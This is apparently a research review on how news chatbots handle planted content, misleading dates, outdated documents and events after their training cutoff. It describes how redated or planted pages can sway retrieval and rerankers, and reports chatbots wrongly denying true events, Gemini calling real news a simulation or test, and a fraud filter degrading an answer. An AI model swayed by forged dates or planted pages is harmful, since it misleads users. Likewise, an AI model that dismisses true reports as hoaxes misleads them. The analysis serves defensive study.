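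The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% of the news questions correctly, often within hours of the event. GPT-5 managed 85% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69%. The answer options somewhat inflated these scores, since accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points in a smaller test without them. Accuracy was 89–97% with search on and 51–61% with it off. Many of the correct answers without search probably came from inference and elimination, because every model's knowledge cutoff was earlier than the test. Search may expose chatbots to planted content, but without it they would miss a large part of the news.

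Most of the mistakes also came from search. In 39% of the 1,497 errors the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 33% it had found a related page with different details. Misreading the correct page accounted for only 3%. Chatbots that faithfully report what they retrieve will do well when the page is right, but the same habit carries a hoax into the answer when the page is wrong. (In 8% of errors the chatbot had the evidence and overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs, a cause of false denial that a later section takes up.)

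Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, against 89–91% in the other five languages. The models' searches often missed the local article and returned an English page instead, although the models understood Hindi well enough. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10%, a figure from an English industry site. Suzgun and colleagues didn't test hoaxes in Hindi, but a planted page may face less competition in a language where correct local reports are harder to retrieve.

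The researchers also slipped a false detail into some of the American and Canadian questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by members of the team, gives the results for four of the chatbots, which had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions:

| | Flagged the false detail | Gave the correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
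| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | Not given in the summary | 19% |

Gemini and Claude detected most of the false details but often still chose a wrong answer. Grok detected fewer but did best overall, because its search often retrieved the correct facts anyway. The falsehood in this test came from the user's question rather than the web, which makes the test closer to NewsGuard's leading prompts than to Germain's page. Some failures in NewsGuard's and NPR's audits may also have come from the wording of the question, without any planted page reaching the chatbot. Controlled experiments can separate the effect of the wording from that of a planted page by placing a false passage among the retrieved documents, as a later section describes.

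### Does the Pravda network change models or fill voids?

The largest known attempt to plant news for chatbots may be the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to NewsGuard's methodology page, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many AI-generated, to spread 207 false claims, an average of about 17,000 articles per claim. NewsGuard believes the network exists to "infect" AI models. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), ten chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, either repeating them or giving no answer.

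The articles could reach chatbot answers in two ways, which call for different defenses. They might enter training data and change the model, so that it repeats the claims even without searching. Removing duplicates from the training data would help only in part, since the usual methods compare wording and miss articles that make the same claim in different words or another language. Alternatively, the articles might leave the model unchanged but turn up in searches on subjects that few reliable sources cover. Publishing accurate pages on those subjects, or ranking the network's sites lower, would then solve most of the problem without retraining the model.

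The audits fit the second explanation somewhat better. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The corrections that Full Fact saw within days also suggest that search was responsible, because companies don't retrain a model that quickly. And if the network had changed the models, chatbots should repeat its claims more often than other falsehoods. The failure rate for its claims was 24% in May 2025, including non-answers, compared with 35% for false claims in general three months later. This is weak evidence because the claims and months differed, but it gives no sign that 17,000 copies gave the network a special advantage.

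None of this rules out an effect on training. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. If a modest number of accurate articles can do that, a much larger number of false ones could plausibly make answers worse. NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found similar patterns for other countries with little media freedom, which suggests that a government that controls most of the text in a language can influence the models trained on it. The Pravda network doesn't have such control in English, where its articles compete with a vast amount of other reporting.

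One direct test would be to switch off search and ask a recent model about false claims that the network spread heavily before the model's knowledge cutoff, along with equally obscure false claims that few sites had copied. If the model repeated both equally often, the network's volume would have had little effect on the model itself. If it repeated the network's claims more often, better search results alone would not be enough to prevent the problem.

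## Do language models prefer text that carries a recent date?

When a model decides which search results to rely on, it often sees a date beside each one. If models favor recent dates, a preference researchers call *recency bias*, anyone can make a planted page more persuasive by changing its date. The experiments that people cite as evidence of this bias give models three different tasks: ranking passages, choosing between two versions of a page, and noticing that an old document no longer applies.

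### False dates on unchanged passages

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested language models as rerankers. For each of 129 search queries, a model ranked the 100 passages that a keyword search had returned. The researchers then put a false publication date in front of every passage and had the model rank the list again. They dated the top passage from the first ranking 1 January 1926, the next one 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the hundredth, so ranking by recency alone would have reversed the list.

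All seven models moved passages with newer dates toward the top. The average date in the top ten shifted later by between 0.8 years (Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B) and 4.78 years (Meta's Llama 3 8B). The largest move by a single passage was 95 places.

The figure of 4.78 years depends on how the researchers spaced the dates. Neighboring passages were a year apart, so one year equals one place in the ranking. If one passage moved from 58th place into the top ten and pushed out the tenth, the top ten would become 4.8 years newer on average. Completely reversing the ranking would make it 90 years newer. If the dates had been a month apart, the reshuffling that produced the 4.78-year figure would have produced a shift of about five months.

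The design also meant that the top ten could only get newer. It began with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved into it would make it newer, even if the model was shuffling passages at random. Random shuffling would also make the upper half of the list newer and the lower half older, a pattern that Fang and colleagues treat as further evidence of bias. Ranking the list a second time without dates would have shown how much of the movement the dates caused, but they report no such control.

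Their other test comes closer to measuring a preference. They paired passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant and asked a model to choose the better one. They then dated the model's choice 1980 and the rejected passage 2025, and asked again. Llama 3 8B reversed 25% of its choices, Llama 3 70B 21%, Qwen2.5 7B 12% and Qwen2.5 72B 9%. This shows that a date can change a model's choice between two similarly good passages, but the test didn't examine whether a recent date can make a model prefer a poor passage to a good one.

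Some of these reversals might have happened with any change to the text. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six open models on questions where the date was irrelevant, changing only the current date in the system prompt. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 typically changed whether a model answered correctly on 6.6% of questions. These changes mostly canceled out, so overall accuracy moved by only about two points. Shifting the date by one day still affected 4.3% of questions, about as many as changing how many questions were processed at once.

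That is instability rather than a preference for recent dates. The two studies are too different to subtract one percentage from the other, but Qwen2.5 72B's 9% is weaker evidence of a preference than Llama 3 8B's 25%. A simple control would be to put the 2025 date on the passage the model had already chosen. If the model still switched, the newer date couldn't be the reason.

All seven of Fang's models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger model in a family usually reacted less to the dates, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Not every reversal is a mistake either, because some questions call for the newer passage, and the researchers didn't separate those from the rest. The experiment suggests that the web spammer's trick of putting a new date on an old page can also work on a language model when the competing pages are otherwise close.

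### When the collection date matches the question

A page's collection date comes from the crawler, not the author. But fetching last year's timetable today doesn't bring back last year's sailings.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand this by giving five open models two versions of a Wikipedia page with different answers to the same question. One question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025.

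| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the Wikipedia edit | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Team listed | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Collection dates, arrangement A | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection dates, arrangement B | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The correct answer is the Boston Bruins in both arrangements, because the newer version was already eight days old on the date in the question. That version also lists Columbus among Harris's former teams. The prompt included the dates of both edits and an explanation that a collection date is only the date when somebody fetched the copy.

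Switching from arrangement A to B still cut accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77% to 28%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51% to 4%. In most cases where a model stopped giving the correct answer, it gave the outdated one instead.

In arrangement B, the outdated version has the earlier collection date, but it gains a match with the date in the question. Although the result looks like recency bias, a preference for the latest collection date would have produced the opposite result.

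To test whether the models instead favored whichever copy had the earliest collection date, the researchers gave the outdated version the question's date and the newer version the day before. On the 497 pages where this was possible, accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points, so matching the question's date mattered whether the other copy's date was earlier or later. Four of the five models also lost 28 to 39 points without an exact match, when the outdated version's collection date was one day after the question's date and the newer version's was seven days after it. When both dates were months away from the question's date, swapping them made little difference.

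Telling the models not to use collection dates to choose between versions hardly helped. On a separate set of 128 pages, the swap still lowered scores by 37.9 to 50.8 points with that instruction. The effect also didn't depend on facts the models had learned in training. With invented organizations, the models scored nearly 100% when no collection dates were present, and the swap lowered scores by more than 90 points.

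OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did far better. On the 128 Wikipedia pages, the swap lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by about 1 point and Claude's by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the reasoning effort, and these losses could be due to chance. On the invented records, both models answered everything correctly at high effort. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra lost 0.4 points and Claude lost 14.1. Most of Claude's loss came from the strict marking, which required an exact answer. In the harder arrangement, only one of its 256 answers gave the outdated fact alone. The other answers that lost marks also contained the correct fact.

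Reasoning before answering may explain part of this improvement. Letting Qwen3.5 35B reason cut its loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8 points even though it also reasons. Since neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 lets developers turn reasoning off completely, the test can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

Oh and colleagues assigned the collection dates themselves, so their figures don't show how often live systems make this mistake. But outdated text could easily have the later collection date. A search tool might fetch the official ferry page one day and an old copy of it from another site the next. Someone who wanted the old timetable to look current could upload it at a new address and wait for a crawler, without writing any false date.

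Developers can take two fairly easy precautions. The first is to leave collection dates out of what the model sees. When the researchers showed models the real date on which they had fetched both versions, accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no collection date, although the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five models. The second is to have a program pick the latest version from before the date in the question and show the model only that one. For questions about the earlier of two dates, this raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with showing both versions. This second precaution works only if the program knows that the two texts are versions of the same page.

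### Genuine documents that no longer apply

A document can mislead a model even when its date is correct and nobody planted it. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. A legal guide from 2020 that explains the doctrine was right when it appeared but would mislead someone who relied on it today.

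Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They first asked 12 models about medical advice without giving them any documents. The models answered 88–100% of questions correctly when the advice had changed years before, but only 61–90% when the change was recent. The recent questions may have been harder in other ways, but the result suggests that models' own knowledge lags behind changes, which is the opposite of a preference for new information.

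The researchers then gave models a document containing the old advice and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. After seeing a single document, four open models got between 17% and 91% of these answers wrong, depending on the model and subject. For the larger and newer GPT-5.5, 74 of its 83 correct medical answers became wrong, but only 12 of 46 in law.

The wording of the prompt caused many of the open models' errors. It labeled the outdated document "most current" and instructed the model to follow it over prior knowledge, so a model that gave the old answer was partly doing as instructed. With a neutral label and no such instruction, the document overturned 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct medical answers and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Changing only the label to "most current" raised these rates to 61% and 34%, while adding only the instruction raised them to 75% and 66%.

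The label had much the same effect on Qwen as a false date but barely affected Llama, while the instruction had a large effect on both. A developer who tells a chatbot to trust whatever it retrieves may therefore cause more errors than a forged date would. But when open models were given the same instruction and up-to-date documents, they corrected 97–100% of the medical answers they had got wrong. They followed the document they were given, whether it was new or old.

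### What does a validity boundary add?

For 50 of the reversals, official sources clearly showed the date when the old advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the old document and asked the same question twice, once with a date before that change and once with a date after it. A perfect model would always switch answers, because the document's advice was right only before the change.

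The table shows how many percentage points the share of old answers fell between the two dates. A model that always switched would score 100.

| | Dates only | Boundary stated in a sentence | Boundary stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Dates alone had little effect, but the two large models switched almost every time when the prompt stated the boundary. The researchers conclude that capable models can apply an explicit rule about validity but don't reliably infer one from dates.

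The dates-only condition tests whether a model remembers that the advice changed, as well as whether it can reason about time, so a poor result doesn't necessarily show poor reasoning about time. For example, if you have a ferry timetable from 2024 and know that today is 20 May 2026, you still can't tell whether the timetable has changed unless you have heard about the change from somewhere else. Stating the boundary reduces the problem to comparing two dates. The researchers' analysis of the large models' internal workings fits this account, since the components that responded to the boundary also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with deciding whether a number exceeded a threshold.

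A ferry company should mark its old timetable "valid until 1 March 2026" as well as giving its publication date. Laws and technical standards often include this information already. A retrieval system could pass it to the model in a separate field.

But a missing or incorrect boundary can do harm. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to check whether answers cited internet standards that a newer document had replaced. With a correct record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed those old standards as still in force. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each caught 23 of those 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but with the altered record GPT-5.5 caught only 9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 1.

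Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't solve the problem. A warning that the record was incomplete helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini catch most of the outdated standards they had been missing, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid.

A boundary is also a claim, and somebody who plants a page can invent one. "From 1 June the 19:30 sailing no longer runs" takes no more effort to write than a false publication date. A system should therefore take boundaries from whoever has the authority to set them, such as the ferry company for its timetable or a parliament for its laws. (A later section looks at whether models can recognize a planted report of a new event.)

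### Does it help to rank recent documents higher?

If outdated documents cause errors, a reranker could try to keep them away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested one that scores each document as follows:

*score* = 0.5 × *similarity* + 0.5 × *recency* + 0.1 × *replacement*

*Similarity* measures how closely the document's meaning fits the question. *Recency* runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. *Replacement* is 1 if the text contains wording about one document replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

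Suppose a collection covers 2016 to 2026 and contains two ferry timetables, neither with such wording (the similarity figures are invented):

| | Similarity | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old timetable, dated 2024 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| New timetable, dated 2026 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Old timetable with a false date of 2026 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

When the dates are accurate, the new timetable ranks above the old one, even though the old one matches the question's wording slightly better. Changing one year reverses the order.

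The results show the same weakness. Each question had one up-to-date document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the reranker lowered the rate of answers spoiled by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions, but the rates were still 53–61%. Without dates, three of the four comparisons improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse, but all of these changes could have been due to chance. With incorrect dates, the reranker never selected the up-to-date document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

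A system that gives dates this much weight needs some way to check them, such as comparing a page with earlier copies, because otherwise people can get it to favor their text by putting a false recent date on it.

### When the older text is correct

On 3 March 2017, a German police officer suspects a driver of being drunk and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order is unlawful under the law at the time. A change that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets police order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases, so the same order would be lawful today.

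*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this case in a set of 312 questions about German statutes. The answers to 197 of them depend on at least one older version of a law, so a model that always applies the newest text will get those wrong.

The researchers divided these 197 questions at October 2014 and compared three models' scores on a 0-to-1 scale. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the more recent cases. Prior and colleagues suggest that search tools favor newer pages and so return the current law. The search could also fail without any preference for new pages if few pages contain the text of a law as it stood in 2008. The models showed no significant gap when they answered without search or from a database of old and new statutes, and the researchers call their evidence for recency bias mixed.

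Making the date a strict condition worked better. A program read the date of the case from the question and removed every version of the law that was not in force then. On questions that needed only one old provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 81% of the time with this filter, compared with 64% using web search and 35% from memory. GPT-5.2 was right 73% of the time with the filter, 47% with web search and 50% from memory. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right.

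### Is recency bias one tendency or several?

It is several. If it were one tendency, a model that resisted it in one test should tend to resist it in the others. Two of Alibaba's models took part in the three main experiments, and they don't fit that pattern:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reversed by false publication dates (Fang) | 12% | 9% |
| Accuracy lost when collection dates were swapped, on 497 pages (Oh) | 40 points | 50 points |
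| Correct medical answers overturned by an outdated document (Ahmed) | 76% | 85% |

The larger model resisted false publication dates slightly better but did worse on the other two tests. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only two models and some of the differences are small, but it shows no sign of a general weakness that shrinks as models grow.

Studies of what AI systems cite have also had mixed results. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI answer engines cited newer pages than Google did. Among pages the researchers could date, the median age for questions about cars was 148 to 217 days for the AI engines and 493 days for Google. This may reflect which pages the engines' search tools return rather than what the models prefer. By contrast, *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models cited older scientific papers than human authors did, especially when contrasting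 one finding with another. For those contrasts, four of the six models had a clear gap of 1.6 to 3.1 years.

The distinction matters because each tendency needs a different remedy. Suppose the last ferry moved from 21:00 to 19:30 in March, and a chatbot gives the wrong time:

| What happened | Why the chatbot was wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody put a new date on the old timetable | The reranker favors recent dates | Checking when the text first appeared |
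| A crawler fetched an old copy on the day the user asks about | The model matches the collection date to the question | Leaving out collection dates, or choosing the version by program |
| The search found only the old timetable | The model follows the document it receives | Stating when the timetable stopped applying |
| The user asked about a sailing in February, and the search returned the new timetable | The search favors current pages | Filtering by the date in the question |

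Making the system warier of recent dates would help with the redated timetable and perhaps with the question about February. It would not help when the old timetable is the only document the model receives, and it would make the system slower to accept the last ferry's correct departure time, 19:30.

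## Why do models deny true events that happened after their training?

On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the technology magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had done it. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude and Gemini handled the news correctly. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that the user had mixed up real events with misleading accounts. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes more of the answer, in which ChatGPT attributed the confusion to sensational headlines, social media misinformation, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, and that any "sensational claims" probably came from misinformation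 or hypothetical scenarios.

If someone had made up the capture, both replies would have been good. A model that has no information about the past year may be unable to distinguish a true report of an astonishing event from a hoax.

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, 15 months before the raid, and the magazine called its answer "expected behavior". CJR disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably hadn't searched when WIRED asked. A reader commenting on the Slashdot story reported a correct answer from ChatGPT that same afternoon. Claude and Gemini almost certainly did search, because no model in use that morning could have learned of the raid in training.

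Searching didn't always help. The Indian news site Republic World (2026) published a test on 5 January in which ChatGPT drew on news articles about the capture but presented them as speculative. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and cited several sources.

ChatGPT made a similar error on 22 April 2026. It repeatedly denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, more than 100 days after he took office, according to Howling Infinite's personal blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*. One user's account doesn't show how common such denials were.

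A model may deny a true event because it doesn't know today's date, because it doesn't search, or because it searches and rejects what it finds. These causes often combine, but they need different remedies.

### The model does not know the date

A model has no clock. Unless somebody supplies the date, it tends to answer as if its training had only just ended.

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Gemini 3, whose training data ran through 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first and denied that it was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that when Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year, it called them fabricated. It accepted the date only once it could search the internet.

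Gemini had some reason to give more weight to its own search than to articles from a user, who could have forged them. Its mistake was to treat the date itself as implausible. People use a model for a year or more after its training ends, so a model should treat its knowledge as probably out of date.

Telling a model the date may not fully solve this. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested in two ways which year models treat as the current one. They asked models directly, and they gave them the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", to see which verb came next. Continuing with "was" treats the year as past, while "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future verbs outweigh the past ones. In 13 models without training to follow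 instructions, the implied year differed from the last year of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

The researchers then stated a different year in the system prompt of instruction-trained models. When asked directly, the models gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verbs matched it only 1.7% of the time. Further training on text with altered years moved the implied year to the target in just one of eight models.

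The experiment suggests how a model could give today's date correctly and then reason as though it were still two years earlier. It doesn't show that a model with an outdated implied year will deny recent events, because it tested small open models, and choosing a verb is very different from judging a news report.

The date matters because it tells the model how much it could have missed. If ChatGPT had taken 15 months of missing news into account, it would have seen that having no memory of Maduro's capture was almost no evidence against it. (A later section calculates how a model's confidence should fall with elapsed time.)

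### The model does not search

When CJR repeated its question in the Maduro case, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly, which is the best evidence that its earlier error came from not searching. A model can also fail to search because it doesn't have the current date. If it assumes the year is 2024, it has little reason to check who governs Venezuela.

A Perplexity spokesperson gave WIRED a different explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer computing resources to the answer, which may then have relied on old data. If that is right, a filter meant to catch abuse helped cause a false denial. An honest question may resemble a trick more closely when the event is more surprising.

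Search engines dealt with a version of this problem long ago. Google's "query deserves freshness" model detects sudden rises in news coverage and searches, and Maduro's capture would have produced both. A chatbot company could use the same signals to decide when its chatbot should search, but CJR notes that the companies don't disclose how they decide this.

WIRED reminded users that chatbots are likely to have outdated information. CJR objects that this makes users responsible for a decision they can't see or control, and calls it a product defect when a chatbot advertised as having live search doesn't use it for a simple question about current events. CJR has the better argument, because a question about breaking news is the main clue that the system should search.

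### The model searches and rejects what it finds

Models sometimes override correct evidence they have, but probably less often than they fail to find the right page. In the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues, chatbots had the correct evidence and overrode it in 8% of their errors, or about 120 of 12,600 answers (1%).

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Gemini 3 Pro overrode the evidence in its reasoning on several questions about current events. When a search returned news from 2026, the reasoning described it as satire, an alternate reality or a simulation. The prompt stated that it was 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as a further sign that somebody was testing it. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable, because it usually played along with what it took to be a fictional scenario.

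One commenter wondered whether training models to resist instructions hidden in web pages had made Gemini more likely to treat any surprising text as suspect. Nobody in the discussion tested this, but if it is right, training against planted content would make models more likely to deny true events.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence, using difficult questions about fast-changing facts from three existing tests. With search, GPT-5.4 got 70% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%, compared with 49% and 34% without it. (Both models are now several months old.) For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then asked the model again with only the correct pages and, if it succeeded, once more with the other search results added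 back.

The largest group of failures came after the search. Most often, the model could answer from the correct pages alone but failed when the search results also included conflicting ones. If it were simply relying on its memory over the search results, it should also have failed when it saw only the correct pages. Those failures were less common, and some came from misreading a page, so reliance on memory probably explains only a minority of the errors.

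Memory can still play a part when a model sees conflicting pages, because the outdated ones agree with what it already knows. Suppose a chatbot searches for the last ferry and finds one page with the new time of 19:30 and three old pages with 21:00. If it answers "21:00", it may be following its memory, the majority of the pages, or both. Removing the old pages would help in every case. (The next section looks at experiments that give a model a single passage about a new event, which separates these explanations more clearly.)

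### Where does a model's knowledge end?

A model's knowledge becomes patchy well before its stated cutoff date and sometimes extends past it, so the date doesn't cleanly separate what the model knows from what it doesn't.

*LLMLagBench* estimates models' training cutoffs from their answers to questions about news events. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from articles published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about events that a model couldn't easily have predicted, roughly seven for each week. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a program looked for dates after which the scores dropped sharply.

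| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Drops in scores | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Declined to answer after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 | 99% |
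| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | November 2023 | 13% |

All five models gave a training cutoff earlier than the one their developer gave, so asking a chatbot for its cutoff is unreliable. A likely reason is that training data contains little about the last months before a cutoff.

The last column shows that models differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. The prompt asked them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions about events after its last drop, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% and guessed at most of the others. "I don't know" is the correct answer for a model without search, but a guess can be a false denial. The boxer George Foreman died in March 2025, and the researchers give the example of asking when he died and getting the reply that he is still alive as of 2025.

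Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The researchers suggest that such drops may come from different phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine companies had their first drop in the same eight days of February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at once. The later questions may have been harder, or all the companies may have had less web text from then on. The final drop, after which most models' scores were close to zero, is better evidence of a cutoff.

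Old copies of web pages in the training data also make a model's knowledge older than its stated cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' method to find the effective cutoff of some newer models, which is the month whose Wikipedia pages a model predicts best. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B both have training data up to December 2023, but Llama best predicted pages from May 2019 and OLMo2 best predicted pages from September 2018. The older Pythia models had a gap of only six months.

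van Adrichem and colleagues count these gaps as errors, because they wanted to estimate when the training data ended, and their verb test did that better. But Cheng and colleagues were measuring which version of a page a model had learned. Both results can be right. Llama 3.1 8B chooses verbs as if it were about 2022, while much of what it knows about a particular Wikipedia subject may date from 2019.

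A model can deny an event that happened before its stated cutoff. Suppose a ferry time changed in March 2026, and a model's training data, which ends in May 2026, contains 1,000 pages with the old time of 21:00 and five with the new one. The model may insist on 21:00 even though the correct time was in its training data.

A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of one. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. The model might have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. But if it did know, its first answer was wrong because it had learned to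 behave as if its knowledge ended in October.

The researchers point out that companies publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that a model knows nothing about later events. Some companies may base the cutoff only on the main phase of training, even though data from later phases adds a little newer information.

### What do developers tell their models?

The clearest examples come from Anthropic, which publishes system prompts for its Claude apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published version is used in some chats with web search off. It adds that the updates don't apply to developers who use Claude through its programming interface, who therefore have to supply the date and any recent facts themselves. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its instructions,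 and it described additional web search instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish.

The instructions have changed over time. PromptLayer's *What We Can Learn from Anthropic's System Prompt Updates* quotes a rule from late 2024 that Claude "never says events are unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". That would prevent a denial like ChatGPT's, but taken literally it would also stop Claude from calling a hoax inaccurate. Anthropic also used to tell Claude to mention its training cutoff when asked about current news. For Sonnet 4.5, the Claude model in WIRED's test, it replaced that instruction with one to search automatically, which may be why Claude did well that morning.

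The version for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, combines several approaches:

- **The date.** The prompt gives the current date and states that Claude's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to somebody today.
- **Selected facts.** The prompt includes the notice about two suspended Claude models that the first section described. Claude should confirm the suspension, and look for newer information if it can search.
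- **Search.** For current events, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated, and point the user to web search.
- **Neutrality.** Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't check without searching.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same neutrality rule, with a June cutoff. The prompts show how Anthropic wants its current models to behave, but not how often the models comply. They suggest that the company still considers false denial a risk, since it would otherwise have little reason to tell Claude not to deny a particular event.

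### What would these instructions do to a planted claim?

Suppose a user writes that the ferry company has cancelled its evening sailings. This could be true, or it could be a hoax the user has read, and the instructions affect the two cases differently.

| Instruction | If the report is true | If the claim is a hoax |
|---|---|---|
| State today's date | Makes a denial less likely | Makes a denial less likely too |
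| State selected recent facts | Confirms it, if the list covers it | Exposes it, if it contradicts the list |
| Search | Usually finds confirmation | May find a correction, or only the hoax |
| Neither confirm nor deny without search | Avoids a false denial | Avoids false adoption, but doesn't debunk it |

Telling a model the date makes it more open to both true and invented claims, much like raising the recency prior in the first section's example. It is still worth doing, because the date is true and a model without it judges claims on a false assumption.

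A list of recent facts in the system prompt makes a model less likely to deny true events or believe planted claims about the subjects on the list. For example, a planted page claiming that Anthropic never restored access to its models would contradict the notice in Opus 5's prompt. But a system prompt has room for very few facts, so it will almost never include something like a ferry timetable, and any fact in it can become outdated.

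Someone could also forge such a notice. Anthropic warns Claude that users can add text that appears to come from the company, and tells it to be cautious with such text, especially if it encourages Claude to act against its values. A forged notice about a new event might not encourage that, so the system needs to track whether text came from the developer, the user or a web page.

Search is most effective at keeping models from denying major news, because thousands of reports soon confirm a real event like Maduro's capture. But it can also expose them to planted content. If the only page about the evening sailings is the hoax, a chatbot that would otherwise admit it didn't know may repeat the falsehood and cite the page.

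The neutral answer is the safest when a model can't search. On 3 January, ChatGPT could have replied that Maduro was president when its information ended in September 2024, and that it couldn't tell what had happened since. That would have been accurate whether or not the capture was real. But someone who asks about a hoax gets no correction, and NewsGuard would count such a reply as a failure to answer. The model can make the reply more useful by giving the last information it has and saying where to check. For the ferry, it could say that evening sailings were running in May 2026 and that the company's timetable will show whether they still are.

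## Can a model tell a true new claim from a planted one?

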